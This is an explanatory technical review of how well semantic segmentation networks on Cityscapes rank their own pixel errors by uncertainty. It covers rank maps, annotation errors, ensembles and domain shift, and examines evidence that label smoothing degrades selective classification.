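A drawback of ranks is that they magnify small differences. If 60% of a smoothed network's pixels have MSPs spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.81, a change of only 0.001 moves a pixel by six percentage points in the ranking. Mottled colours on a plain stretch of road may therefore reflect only tiny differences in MSP. It helps to check them against a raw map with its colour scale stretched to the network's range.

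### Reliability diagrams and two-colour maps

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each ECE bin against its average confidence. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, call a model overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, which puts the points below the diagonal. A rank map cannot show this kind of overconfidence because it discards the probabilities.

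But the reliability diagram doesn't show where pixels are in the image, and each bin mixes correct and wrong pixels. In the earlier example, where all the road and kerb pixels had an MSP of 0.9, the diagram would have one point, exactly on the diagonal. The rank map would be a single colour, at rank 0.5, making it obvious that the ranking is useless.

A two-colour map uses one threshold to mark each pixel as certain or uncertain. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2024) similarly uses entropy to judge whether each pixel is likely to be wrong, and reports that this predicted failures well when a Cityscapes network was transferred to Dark Zurich, a set of street scenes that includes night-time images. If the threshold is the one a car will use, the map shows exactly which regions the car would flag. Marking the errors as well splits the pixels into the four groups that Mukhoti and Gal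 count.

A two-colour map gives the same colour to an error just inside the certain group and to one among the most certain 1% of pixels. A slightly stricter threshold would catch the first error, but catching the second would require rejecting almost every pixel. A rank map shows this difference, so it is more useful before anyone has chosen a threshold.

### Risk and the choice of scene

The colours of a rank map show how uncertain pixels are relative to one another, not how often they are wrong. The most uncertain tenth of pixels gets the same colour whether a network mislabels one pixel in a thousand or one in five, even though at least 99% of the pixels in that tenth are correct in the more accurate network. Finding the risk at a threshold requires a curve or a count over many images.

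Some displays start from risk, meaning a chosen measure of error. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, 2024) uses held-out labelled images to keep that measure below a set level, a procedure called risk control. It lets a pixel have several labels and draws heatmaps of the resulting masks as a visual check on the procedure.

One map also cannot show how typical its scene is, so a striking map from one network is weak evidence about other networks or streets. Xia and colleagues publish maps of three scenes, and in one of them a large error ranks as fairly certain even in the hard-label network. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* reports that how well uncertainty matches error depends on the network's architecture and on the class, and that filtering by uncertainty works less well when the data shifts.

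Choosing the scenes at random, before looking at any maps, guards against picking the most dramatic ones. A histogram of the ranks of all wrong pixels in the evaluation set complements the maps. It is flat if the ranking is random and concentrated near 1 if the network detects its errors well.

Comparing two networks is harder when their maps colour different pixels, which can happen because each map shows only its own network's errors. If one network labels a kerb correctly and the other does not, only the second network's map colours the kerb. The cleanest comparison uses pixels that both networks get wrong, as in the sidewalk scene that Xia and colleagues show.

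### When the annotation is wrong

Some of the brightest patches on a rank map come from annotators' mistakes. If a network confidently labels a cyclist as "rider" and the annotation has "person", the map shows an overconfident error even though the network is right.

Rottmann and Reese (2022), in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets*, searched Cityscapes for such mistakes. They grouped adjacent pixels with the same predicted class into regions. A second classifier used each region's shape and average softmax uncertainty to estimate the probability that the prediction was correct. They then looked for regions that had a high estimated probability but did not overlap any annotation of the same class, and inspected the 200 most suspicious in each of the training and validation sets.

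They confirmed annotation mistakes in 115 of the 200 training regions and 106 of the 200 validation regions, counting only mistakes they had no doubt about. A more lenient reading of some traffic lights would have raised the training count to 130.

| Predicted class | Regions inspected | Mistakes confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 99 | 69 |
| Rider | 27 | 23 |
| Bicycle | 48 | 32 |
| Car | 111 | 43 |
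| Traffic light or sign | 100 | 48 |
| Bus, truck or motorcycle | 15 | 6 |

Most of the mistakes in the "rider" row were riders whom annotators had labelled as persons. Many of the rejected candidates came from the labelling rules. For example, the network sometimes detected a real car in the background that the annotation treats as void. Such a car would not appear as an error on a rank map, which leaves out void pixels.

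Rottmann and Reese inspected only the most suspicious regions, so their audit does not give the share of Cityscapes labels that are wrong. It suggests, however, that missed or mislabelled objects explain little of a network's overall error rate. If each of the 106 mistakes in the validation set covered 5,000 pixels, they would make up about 0.05% of all its pixels. But they could matter a lot among the pixels ranked most certain. The most certain 1% of the validation pixels is about 10 million pixels, so a single mislabelled object of 10,000 pixels there would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

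Rottmann and Reese did not examine road, sidewalk or terrain, or the exact position of outlines, so their results cannot show whether a confident error on a sidewalk is the network's fault. Outlines are a likely source of further mistakes, and Xia and colleagues note that pixels at object boundaries are the most sensitive to annotation errors.

The first things to check in a suspicious region are its shape and the photograph at full resolution. Lad and Mueller (2023), in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model*, distinguish objects that annotators overlooked, objects with the wrong class, and misplaced outlines. A thin bright strip along an edge suggests a misplaced outline, while a bright patch the shape of a whole object suggests that the annotators missed the object or gave it the wrong class. The labelling rules, such as the one for gaps between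 leaves, are also worth checking.

The next check is the average probability that a network gives to the annotated class across the region. The network must not have trained on that image, as Lad and Mueller stress, because it could have memorised the mistake. A very low value is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the annotation is wrong. An overconfident network also gives the correct class a low probability when it is wrong, and a second network trained on the same data may make the same mistake. Even among Rottmann and Reese's most suspicious regions, 179 of 400 were not clear annotation mistakes. A person should decide by looking at the photograph, ideally without knowing which label came from the network.

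The same probabilities can help decide which of hundreds of images to inspect first. A small labelling mistake barely changes their plain average over an image. If the annotated class has a probability of 0.95 everywhere except on 5,000 pixels, where it has 0.02, the average over a full Cityscapes image is still 0.948. Lad and Mueller instead weight each pixel by $e^{(1-s)/0.1}$, where $s$ is the probability of its annotated class. This lowers the image's score to 0.05, so it is inspected sooner. The method was particularly effective at finding mislabelled images in their tests on simulated street scenes, where they had inserted the mistakes themselves.

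A region with a confirmed annotation mistake should be treated as void for every network in the comparison. The ranks and curves should then be recomputed and reported with and without the correction. Checking only the confident errors makes a network look better than it is, because annotation mistakes can also hide errors. If the network has learned to label riders as persons, it gets credit wherever the annotators did the same. The same inspection should therefore cover a random sample of confident pixels that count as correct.

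## How confident ordinary Cityscapes models are on their errors

The studies in this section don't vary label smoothing, so they can serve as a baseline for judging its effect on error detection. In ordinary daytime scenes, a good Cityscapes network mislabels about 3% of pixels, and flagging the most uncertain 10% of pixels in each image catches about 80% of those errors. At night, ranking pixels by uncertainty can be little better than random at finding errors.

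### Where the errors are

*Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* maps the errors of three networks on the Cityscapes validation images: a dilated residual network (DRN), which is an older convolutional design, and two transformer-based networks, OneFormer and SegFormer. All three make mistakes in similar places, many of them along object outlines. But an ordinary edge filter predicts the errors poorly, because most edges in a photograph cause no mistakes and the filter misses errors inside objects. The entropy of the network's own output matches the errors much more closely.

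Nekrasov, Shen and Reid (2018), in *Diagnostics in Semantic Segmentation*, sorted the errors of two convolutional networks by type. They call an error a mislocalisation if the predicted class appears nearby in the annotation. Forgiving such errors within 10 pixels on Cityscapes and 5 pixels on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, raised the scores of some classes by more than 20 percentage points.

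The other errors were confusions either between similar classes, such as road and sidewalk or person and rider, or between unrelated ones. For buses, motorcycles and traffic lights, most confusions were with unrelated classes. For road, the two types were about equally common. One of the networks labelled 98.8% of road pixels and 93.0% of sidewalk pixels correctly, but only about 65% of truck and wall pixels.

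When the network is wrong, the correct class is often its second-ranked class. Averaged over classes, the better of the two networks was right on 86.4% of Cityscapes pixels, and on 94.8% when either of its top two classes counted as correct. The second-ranked class was therefore correct for about 60% of the errors. If the top two probabilities are close, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is at most about 0.5, which makes the error easy to catch.

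Nekrasov and colleagues also found that uncertainty falls with distance from an object's boundary. The networks are more certain about large objects because these have more interior. They are less certain, and less accurate, on unusually tall or wide objects and on small ones. A distant pedestrian only a few pixels across, for example, is nearly all boundary. Small size can also cause errors by itself. In a test on a few PASCAL VOC images, enlarging the area around small cars fourfold raised accuracy on them from 42% to 81%.

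On Cityscapes, entropy was highest where the networks confused similar classes, and nearly as high at mislocalisations. It was lower where they confused unrelated classes away from any matching boundary. An entropy threshold is therefore more likely to flag an inaccurate outline than a large region with an unrelated label.

*Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* gives an example in artificial fog, where two networks both mislabel the left side of a street as building. One is very uncertain there and the other is not. Whether a threshold can catch this kind of error therefore depends on the network as well as the scene.

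### How many errors a threshold catches

*Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* measures how many errors fall among the most uncertain pixels. For each image, it sets an entropy threshold that flags at most 5%, 10% or 15% of the pixels. The table gives averages over the validation images, along with the AUROC for telling misclassified pixels from correct ones.

| Network | AUROC | Errors caught, 5% limit | 10% limit | 15% limit |
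|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN D-22 | 0.934 | 49% | 74% | 85% |
| OneFormer, ConvNeXt-L | 0.857 | 54% | 74% | 80% |
| SegFormer-B5 | 0.923 | 64% | 83% | 89% |

With the 10% limit, 26% of the pixels flagged for SegFormer were wrong. The figures imply that SegFormer mislabels about 3% of all pixels and that flagging lowers the error rate among the accepted pixels to about 0.55%. The remaining errors cover roughly 10,000 pixels in a full Cityscapes image, enough for a sizeable piece of sidewalk. Raising the limit to 15% catches only another 6% of the errors.

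DRN has a higher AUROC than SegFormer but catches a smaller share of its own errors at every limit, because it makes more errors and so reaches a small limit sooner.

The ranking also varies by class. For SegFormer, the AUROC was 0.97 for sky and 0.95 for car, but 0.76 for pole, 0.74 for fence, 0.72 for wall and 0.71 for terrain. The classes with low values tend to be rare or thin.

These results come from ranking pixels within each image, which is easier than finding a single threshold that works for all images. Pooling the pixels of all images and ranking them by MSP lowered SegFormer's AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.883, but lowered OneFormer's from 0.882 to 0.727. OneFormer's confidence probably varies in scale from image to image, so a car with a fixed threshold would catch fewer of OneFormer's errors than the table suggests.

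OneFormer is also extremely poorly calibrated. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.79, because it was right on about 97% of pixels but its average confidence was only about 0.18. These confidence values are useless as probabilities, but ranking the pixels within an image by confidence still separates most wrong pixels from correct ones.

### Newer networks in unfamiliar surroundings

In 2023, de Jorge and colleagues tested whether newer segmentation networks were more reliable as well as more accurate. They compared networks that use ResNet encoders, long the standard convolutional design, to three transformer families (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Each network was trained on Cityscapes with its original training recipe.

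They tested the networks on Cityscapes, on IDD, a set of street scenes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and on ACDC, which has scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Such a difference between training and test images is called a domain shift. Some of their results for Cityscapes and ACDC, in percent, are:

| Network | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, ACDC | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
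| ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 46.7 | 0.65 | 19.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 | 60.6 | 0.81 | 20.1 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 18.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 59.4 | 1.93 | 21.4 |

The newer networks lost much less accuracy in bad conditions. Segmenter was no more accurate than the ResNet on Cityscapes but 16 points better on ACDC. Calibration did not improve in the same way. De Jorge and colleagues report that relative calibration error rose about 40-fold for all models between Cityscapes and ACDC. They divided every ECE by that of the best-calibrated model on Cityscapes, so the 40-fold figure is not each network's own increase. In the table, the ECE rises about 30-fold for the ResNet and 11-fold for SegFormer, mainly because SegFormer starts with a higher ECE. All four networks have an ECE of around 20% on ACDC.

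De Jorge and colleagues measured the ranking with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where higher is better. On Cityscapes, the ResNet networks detected their errors significantly better than the newer ones. On ACDC, the newer networks were better at both segmentation and error detection. Within the ResNet families, however, the networks that were more accurate on ACDC had lower PRR.

Comparing networks on clean daytime images can therefore lead to choosing the wrong one for bad weather. The reason the newer networks ranked their errors worse on Cityscapes is less clear, since they differ from the ResNets in several ways. The amount of pre-training data and the length of training made little difference to accuracy or ECE, but that check did not cover PRR.

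Mask2Former, which predicts a set of object masks and combines them into class probabilities for each pixel, is an exception. It was the most accurate network on every dataset and had the best PRR on Cityscapes, but its PRR was much worse on ACDC. Good accuracy under a domain shift therefore does not guarantee good error detection under the same shift.

The results in *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* only weakly support its conclusion, mentioned earlier, that entropy still predicts errors well on the night scenes of Dark Zurich. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.606 for DRN and from 0.857 to 0.595 for OneFormer, and random guessing would score 0.5.

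At an automatically chosen threshold, entropy caught 81% of DRN's errors but flagged 77% of the pixels. Flagging the same number of pixels at random would have caught 77% of the errors. About two thirds of DRN's predictions were wrong, so even a random selection would have been mostly errors. Entropy was somewhat more useful for OneFormer, where flagging 43% of the pixels caught 60% of the errors. The test set has only 50 images, but both networks performed much worse on it than on daytime images.

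### A temperature for each pixel

Temperature scaling with a single temperature fitted on Cityscapes did little to improve calibration on IDD and ACDC. De Jorge and colleagues also tried local temperature scaling, an existing method that trains a small extra network to predict a temperature for each pixel from the image and the segmentation network's logits. The segmentation network stays unchanged.

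Giving each pixel its own temperature can change how pixels rank by confidence. Two pixels with the same logits as the earlier kerb pixel would both have an MSP of 0.85. If the extra network assigns a temperature of 2 to the one in a dark, blurred part of the image, its MSP falls to 0.45, making it much more uncertain than the other. The model still predicts road for both.

This sharply improved the PRR on ACDC, using an extra network trained only on Cityscapes images. It also improved the ECE on ACDC, for some models by more than fitting a single temperature on ACDC images did. The PRR did not improve significantly on Cityscapes or IDD. De Jorge and colleagues found that image information seemed to matter more under a domain shift, while the logits seemed to matter more on Cityscapes. This makes sense if fog or darkness is visible in the image even where the logits indicate high confidence.

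A simpler variant, which sorts images into 16 groups and fits a temperature for each group, did not significantly improve the PRR. Its groups came from Cityscapes, and none of them resembled the images in ACDC.

### Averaging several predictions

Ensembles and test-time augmentation are used to find confident errors by making several predictions for the same pixel. An ensemble uses several networks, or several output heads of one network. Test-time augmentation runs a single network on flipped, enlarged or otherwise altered copies of the image. Both methods average the class probabilities and compute the MSP or entropy from the average.

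Suppose one network labels a sidewalk pixel as road with a probability of 0.95. In an ensemble of ten, six members also give road 0.95 and four give it 0.05. The average for road is 0.59, so the ensemble still mislabels the pixel, but with much less confidence. If all ten members made the same confident mistake, the average would stay at 0.95 and the ensemble would not help.

*Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* found that averaging SegFormer-B5's predictions over five image sizes raised its AUROC on Cityscapes from 0.923 to 0.946. Adding slight noise to the image or using Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in each run, made almost no difference. Scores that measure only the disagreement between predictions were worse than the entropy of the average prediction. On Dark Zurich, using several sizes raised OneFormer's AUROC from 0.595 to 0.701, still far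 below its daytime level.

More recent work applies these methods to foundation models, large networks pre-trained on very broad data. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) combined the encoder of one such model, SAM2, with a new decoder. They trained it on Cityscapes with hard labels and tested it on the original images and on versions with strong artificial rain or fog. Their sub-ensemble has ten decoders that share one encoder, so it takes less computation than ten full networks.

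The ECE columns in the table measure calibration. The "caught" columns measure ranking by giving the share of errors that fall in the more uncertain half of each image. A random ranking would catch about 50%. All values except the times are percentages.

| Method | Time per image | ECE, clear | ECE, rain | ECE, fog | Caught, clear | Caught, rain | Caught, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 59 ms | 0.95 | 5.09 | 3.09 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 80.1 |
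| Test-time augmentation | 203 ms | 1.76 | 0.84 | 7.46 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 77.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 656 ms | 1.30 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 80.2 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| Sub-ensemble | 315 ms | 0.65 | 7.07 | 4.82 | 91.7 | 83.2 | 89.5 |

In rain and fog, the sub-ensemble has a higher ECE than the single prediction but detects more errors, so choosing by ECE alone would reject the better error detector. Test-time augmentation improves both ECE and error detection in rain but worsens both in fog, so a method that helps in one kind of weather may not help in another.

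The sub-ensemble also lowers the mIoU on the original images from 76.6% to 74.4%. It is slow, taking 315 milliseconds per image on the researchers' graphics processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than four metres in that time. Landgraf and colleagues also tried evidential deep learning, which trains a network to estimate its uncertainty in a single run. It had the lowest mIoU in all three conditions and detected only 51% of the errors on clear images.

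The "caught" figures need some caution. The single prediction was right on 92.6% of its certain pixels, so its confident errors cover 3.7% of all pixels. These are 23.8% of its errors, which implies that about 15% of all pixels were wrong, far too many for a network with an mIoU of 77%. The calculation probably counted void pixels as errors. If so, some of the sub-ensemble's advantage may come from being more uncertain on void pixels rather than on real mistakes.

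*U-SEG* (2026) covers more combinations of methods. It uses Mask2Former with three encoders, including the foundation model DINOv2, on Cityscapes and on VIPER, a set of simulated street scenes. It compares 39 configurations, of which one is a single prediction and the rest combine dropout, test-time augmentation and earlier video frames. However, its test of error detection ranks whole images by how badly the network segments them, so a good result means that the system can pick out a badly segmented image, but not necessarily the wrong pixels in it.

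Test-time augmentation was simple and often effective. Combining it with dropout helped most with semantic segmentation calibration, but otherwise rarely beat the better of the two methods alone. Across all tasks, results ranged from about 75% better than a single prediction to more than 100% worse. The worst results were for calibration under a domain shift, on a harder task that also requires telling individual objects apart.

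No combination of dataset and encoder gave a reliable improvement. DINOv2 did not stand out either, though its mIoU on Cityscapes was only 75.2%, against 77.4% for ResNet-50. The comparison also slightly favours the sampling methods, because *U-SEG* reports each configuration's best result over the available uncertainty scores, and there are 11 scores for multiple predictions but only six for a single one.

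### Learning from unlabelled images

Because annotation is slow, semi-supervised training also uses images without labels. In UniMatchV2, a recent method of this kind, the network labels a slightly altered image and then learns to give the same labels to a strongly altered copy. If the first labels are wrong, this training can teach the network to repeat the mistake with more confidence.

*Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares UniMatchV2 with ordinary supervised training of the same network. With labels for half of the Cityscapes training images, the two had similar mIoUs, 84.8% and 84.6%, and the same ECE of 1.1%. But the more uncertain half of each image contained 69.8% of the errors with supervised training and only 51.5% with UniMatchV2, which is hardly better than random. With a smaller encoder, UniMatchV2 improved calibration, lowering the ECE from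 3.6% to 1.1%, but it ranked pixels by uncertainty less well, and the share of errors in the more uncertain half fell from 71.3% to 53.0%.

These shares also imply that about 15% of the pixels were wrong, so the calculation probably included void pixels here too, which could exaggerate the damage. Nobody has marked the void regions in the unlabelled images, so UniMatchV2 may learn to label them confidently, and each such label would count as a confident error. In one published example, it confidently labels several people in a region without annotations, where the supervised network is uncertain.

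On PASCAL VOC, the difference in errors caught was much smaller, at most about four percentage points, so the harm on Cityscapes needs to be confirmed with void pixels excluded. The foggy street is harder to dismiss because both networks mislabelled its left side as building, but the supervised network was uncertain there while UniMatchV2 was confident.

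## The Cityscapes experiment: hard labels against smoothed labels

The networks in the previous section differ in architecture, training data and recipe, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing. Xia and colleagues isolated it by training the same segmentation network on Cityscapes four times, changing only the smoothing strength α. With α = 0.2, the mIoU was half a point higher than with hard labels, but the AURC, which is the average risk over all coverages, almost doubled.

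### Four networks that differ only in α

The network is DeepLabV3+, a convolutional design from 2018, with a ResNet-101 encoder. Xia and colleagues trained one copy with hard labels (α = 0) and three with smoothed labels (α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). Each copy trained for 30,000 steps, with 16 crops of 768 by 768 pixels per step. That makes 480,000 crops per copy, or about 160 for each of the 2,975 training images.

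They altered the training images only by random cropping, mirroring and colour changes. They left out the popular techniques MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images, because these also change the labels. MixUp, for example, blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, which would soften the targets even at α = 0.

Xia and colleagues write in the main text that they trained all models from scratch, but in the appendix they describe a ResNet-101 encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. The appendix is probably right about Cityscapes, because it also lists a learning rate for the encoder that is a tenth of the rate for the rest of the network, a common way to preserve what pre-trained layers have learned.

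The appendix does not identify the exact ImageNet weights. This matters a little, because many public ImageNet weights were trained with label smoothing. If these were too, the "hard-label" network was already exposed to some smoothing through its encoder's pretraining. The experiment would still be a fair test of adding smoothing during segmentation training, as long as all four networks started from the same weights.

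They randomly split the 500 validation images into 100 for tuning and 400 for the results, and evaluated all four networks on the same sample of 2 million pixels.

### A worse ranking at almost the same accuracy

| α | mIoU | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard labels) | 71.8% | 0.49% |
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 0.75% |
| 0.2 | 72.3% | 0.93% |
| 0.3 | 71.7% | 0.90% |

Averaged over all coverages, about one accepted pixel in 200 was wrong with hard labels, against one in 108 with α = 0.2.

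Accuracy cannot explain the gap, since at full coverage the hard-label network mislabelled 5.5% of pixels and the one with α = 0.2 mislabelled 5.6%. (One of the paper's plots labels these as mIoU, but they must be error rates, since the mIoUs are around 72%.) At these error rates, an oracle that ranked every error last would have an AURC of about 0.15% and 0.16% respectively. The hard-label network's AURC is 0.34 points above the oracle's, and the smoothed network's is 0.77 points above. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) falls from about 94% to 86% with smoothing.

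Smoothing raised the mIoU slightly without reducing the share of wrong pixels. The mIoU gives all 19 classes equal weight, so the smoothed network may have gained a little on rare classes and lost a little on common ones. But both differences are small and could be due to chance.

Label smoothing does the least harm when the system accepts nearly all of its predictions. Across their main experiments, Xia and colleagues found that smoothed networks had about the same risk as hard-label ones at high coverage, or slightly lower, but that their risk quickly became higher by comparison as coverage fell. On Cityscapes, the gap between hard labels and α = 0.2 is 0.1 points at full coverage but averages 0.44 points over the whole curve, so it must exceed 0.44 at some lower coverages. A designer who sets a strict threshold for safety therefore lowers coverage to where smoothing does the most harm.

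More than half of the increase in AURC was already present at α = 0.1, the value that Szegedy and colleagues used when they introduced label smoothing. AURC improves by only 0.03 points from α = 0.2 to 0.3, which is weak evidence that the damage levels off. *Label smoothing Selective classification*, published by ENSTA U2IS, the French laboratory where some of the researchers work, lists only one released segmentation network for each α. Training the same network again with a different random seed could easily reverse a difference this small.

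The near-doubling is much harder to attribute to chance. Xia and colleagues also retrained their models with new random seeds and data splits between the preprint, *Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It* (2024), and the final version, and reached the same conclusion. This is somewhat reassuring, though less so than several runs with a reported spread would be.

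The effect may be larger or smaller in a stronger network. DeepLabV3+ is the only segmentation architecture in the experiment, and its mIoU here is almost ten points below that of the SegFormer-B5 in the previous section.

Results by class are also missing. The additional confident errors could be mostly on buildings and vegetation, where they would rarely endanger anyone, or on people and sidewalks. An AURC over all pixels cannot distinguish these cases. The four networks are public, so anyone with the Cityscapes validation images could compute the curves for each class and resample whole images to put error bars on the table above.

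### Where the confident errors are

The rank maps compare the hard-label network with the one trained at α = 0.2. In the sidewalk scene from the first section, both networks label the patch on the left of the image as road. The patch ranks as fairly uncertain on the hard-label network's map, but on the smoothed network's map it is bright yellow, meaning it is among the most certain pixels.

Xia and colleagues did not connect either network to a driving system, so it is not known how often such an error would lead to a bad manoeuvre. That would depend, for example, on whether the planned path crosses the patch and whether another sensor detects the kerb.

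In the maps that include the correct pixels, the ranks tend to change smoothly across the image with hard labels. The smoothed network has large areas of low uncertainty, and the uncertainty rises suddenly near object boundaries, some of which are in the wrong place.

A small example shows why this is a problem. Suppose one row of pixels changes from road to sidewalk at column 500, but both networks put the boundary at column 520. Both then misclassify 20 columns of sidewalk as road. If the smoothed network is uncertain only within 5 columns of its predicted boundary, 15 of those 20 columns rank about as certain as open road. If the hard-label network's uncertainty starts to rise 30 columns before its predicted boundary, all 20 rank as at least slightly less certain than open road.

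Imprecise annotations may cause some of the yellow strips, but they would not explain why two networks rank the same prediction so differently.

Another scene is less favourable to the case against smoothing. A large area at the lower left, near the road's median strip, is mislabelled, and much of it ranks as certain with either network. The smoothed network's most confident errors mostly follow a change of texture on the strip and largely coincide with the hard-label network's. Xia and colleagues suspect that the correct label is unclear there. The smoothed network also has confident errors along the strip's right-hand border.

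Hard labels therefore don't prevent overconfident errors, and a confident error in a smoothed network is not always due to the smoothing. The risk-coverage curves over 400 images are better evidence of how much difference smoothing makes overall.

### The same comparison on photographs

Xia and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, where a network makes one prediction per image, so correlated pixels are not a problem. They trained two very different networks from scratch, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S-16), and evaluated them on 40,000 photographs.

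| α | Error, ResNet-50 | AURC, ResNet-50 | Error, ViT | AURC, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0% | 6.55% | 25.9% | 7.51% |
| 0.1 | 22.6% | 7.25% | 25.3% | 7.68% |
| 0.2 | 22.6% | 7.62% | 25.0% | 7.93% |
| 0.3 | 22.7% | 7.89% | 25.1% | 8.26% |

On Cityscapes, label smoothing reduces errors at full coverage by up to 0.4 points for the ResNet and 0.9 for the transformer, but the AURC gets worse with every increase in α.

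At α = 0.2, the AURC is 16% higher than with hard labels for the ResNet and 6% higher for the transformer, compared with 90% higher on Cityscapes. Much of this difference comes from the error rates. A network that is wrong on 23% of images has an AURC of almost 2.9% even with a perfect ranking, so the same loss of ranking quality raises it by a smaller percentage. The PRR falls from about 82% to 76% for the ResNet and from 83% to 79% for the transformer. The eight-point drop on Cityscapes is still the largest of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

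The effect looks much larger under a strict risk limit. If at most 1% of the accepted predictions may be wrong, the hard-label ResNet can accept 15.7% of the photographs, or about 6,260. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the shares are 0.05%, 0.06% and 0.02%, or roughly 20, 24 and 8 photographs. A 1% limit allows no errors among fewer than 100 images, so these three numbers mainly reflect where the first mistake happens to fall in each ranking, and the differences between them are not meaningful. The drop from thousands of photographs to a couple of dozen at most does show that smoothing has put errors at the very top of the ranking.

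For example, both ResNets classify a photograph labelled "mashed potato" as meat loaf. With hard labels, this prediction is more uncertain than 74% of all predictions, but with label smoothing (α = 0.2) it is more uncertain than only 11%. For a hot dog that both networks classify as a Band-Aid, the figure falls from 70% to 12%. Xia and colleagues chose these photographs as illustrations, and they note that some such images could reasonably have more than one label.

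Smoothing can also worsen the ranking even when it doesn't improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet (another convolutional design) made slightly more errors with smoothing than without, and its AURC rose from 6.23% with hard labels to 10.17% at α = 0.3.

Xia and colleagues found that smoothing also raised the AURC on data other than images. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the AURC rose from 3.82% to 4.50%, even though the error rate fell from 12.7% to 12.2%. On two small tables of customer data, the AURC rose from 1.65% to 2.11% and from 2.98% to 3.56%. These tests used a much larger α of 0.6, which with two classes gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3. They are also less precise, because small datasets contain few errors for estimating the curve.

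### Sketches among the photographs

A driving system most needs its uncertainty estimates in conditions that the training data did not cover. Xia and colleagues tested a similar case by mixing the 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, using networks trained only on photographs. The table shows what the ResNet-50 accepted at 10% coverage, or 9,088 images.

| α | Photographs accepted | Of these, wrong | Sketches accepted | Of these, wrong |
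|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,940 | 94 (1.2%) | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 (2.3%) | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 (3.3%) | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 (3.8%) | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) |

Smoothing the labels with α = 0.2 raised the number of accepted errors from 168 to 774, and more than three quarters of the additional errors were sketches. The smoothed network accepted about twice as many sketches as the hard-label network and was wrong on almost a quarter of them. Yet its error rate over the whole mixture was slightly lower, at 51.8% against 52.6%. Xia and colleagues propose that smoothing reduces the largest logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, so confident mistakes on unfamiliar images move up the ranking.

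The vision transformer is a partial exception. Its AURC on the mixture barely changed with moderate smoothing, from 26.46% with hard labels to 26.32% at α = 0.1 and 26.42% at α = 0.2, then rose to 27.08% at α = 0.3. But at 10% coverage, the number of errors it accepted rose from 125 with hard labels to 357 at α = 0.2. In the AURC, a small gain in accuracy across most of the curve can offset a large loss among the most confident predictions.

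The sketch results cannot predict how a segmentation network trained on smoothed labels would behave in fog, because a line drawing differs from a photograph in other ways than a foggy street differs from a clear one. Xia and colleagues evaluated their DeepLabV3+ networks only on the daytime scenes of Cityscapes. The obvious next test is to run the four published networks on ACDC's bad-weather and nighttime scenes.

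### Changing the score does not help

The MSP might be an especially bad choice of score for smoothed networks, so Xia and colleagues also measured the other three scores from the second section. These are the AURCs for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs:

| Score | Hard labels | α = 0.2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the MSP | 6.55% | 7.62% | 16% |
| DOCTOR | 6.57% | 7.78% | 18% |
| Entropy | 6.79% | 9.36% | 38% |
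| Energy | 11.23% | 12.96% | 15% |

All four scores get worse with label smoothing, and the MSP remains the best. Xia and colleagues describe the three softmax scores as behaving very similarly. They do all change in the same direction, but this description understates the difference for entropy. Entropy is only slightly worse than the MSP with hard labels, but its AURC is 1.74 points higher than the MSP's with α = 0.2.

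This could matter for segmentation, where entropy is a popular score. Most studies in the previous section that flag each image's most uncertain pixels use it. Entropy depends on how the probability spreads over all the classes, and Cityscapes has 19 classes while ImageNet has 1,000, so the drop in performance may be larger or smaller on street scenes than on ImageNet. Until someone measures it, the MSP is the safer default for a segmentation network trained with label smoothing. Xia and colleagues also found that rescaling the logits after training recovers much of the lost performance, which none of these four scores does.

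### Earlier signs of the problem

According to Xia and colleagues, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that smoothing can make misclassified images harder to detect. Those studies compared many training techniques, and they tested smoothing only on convolutional image classifiers and at a single value of α. The newer experiments add the transformer, the segmentation network and the range of smoothing strengths. The earlier studies provide evidence from another research group for the effect in image classification, but the segmentation result still lacks an independent check.

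Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested how well 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers could reject their own errors. Many accurate networks were surprisingly poor at it. Xia and colleagues looked up the training recipes for some of the weak performers and found label smoothing in those for EfficientNet, DeiT, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, among others.

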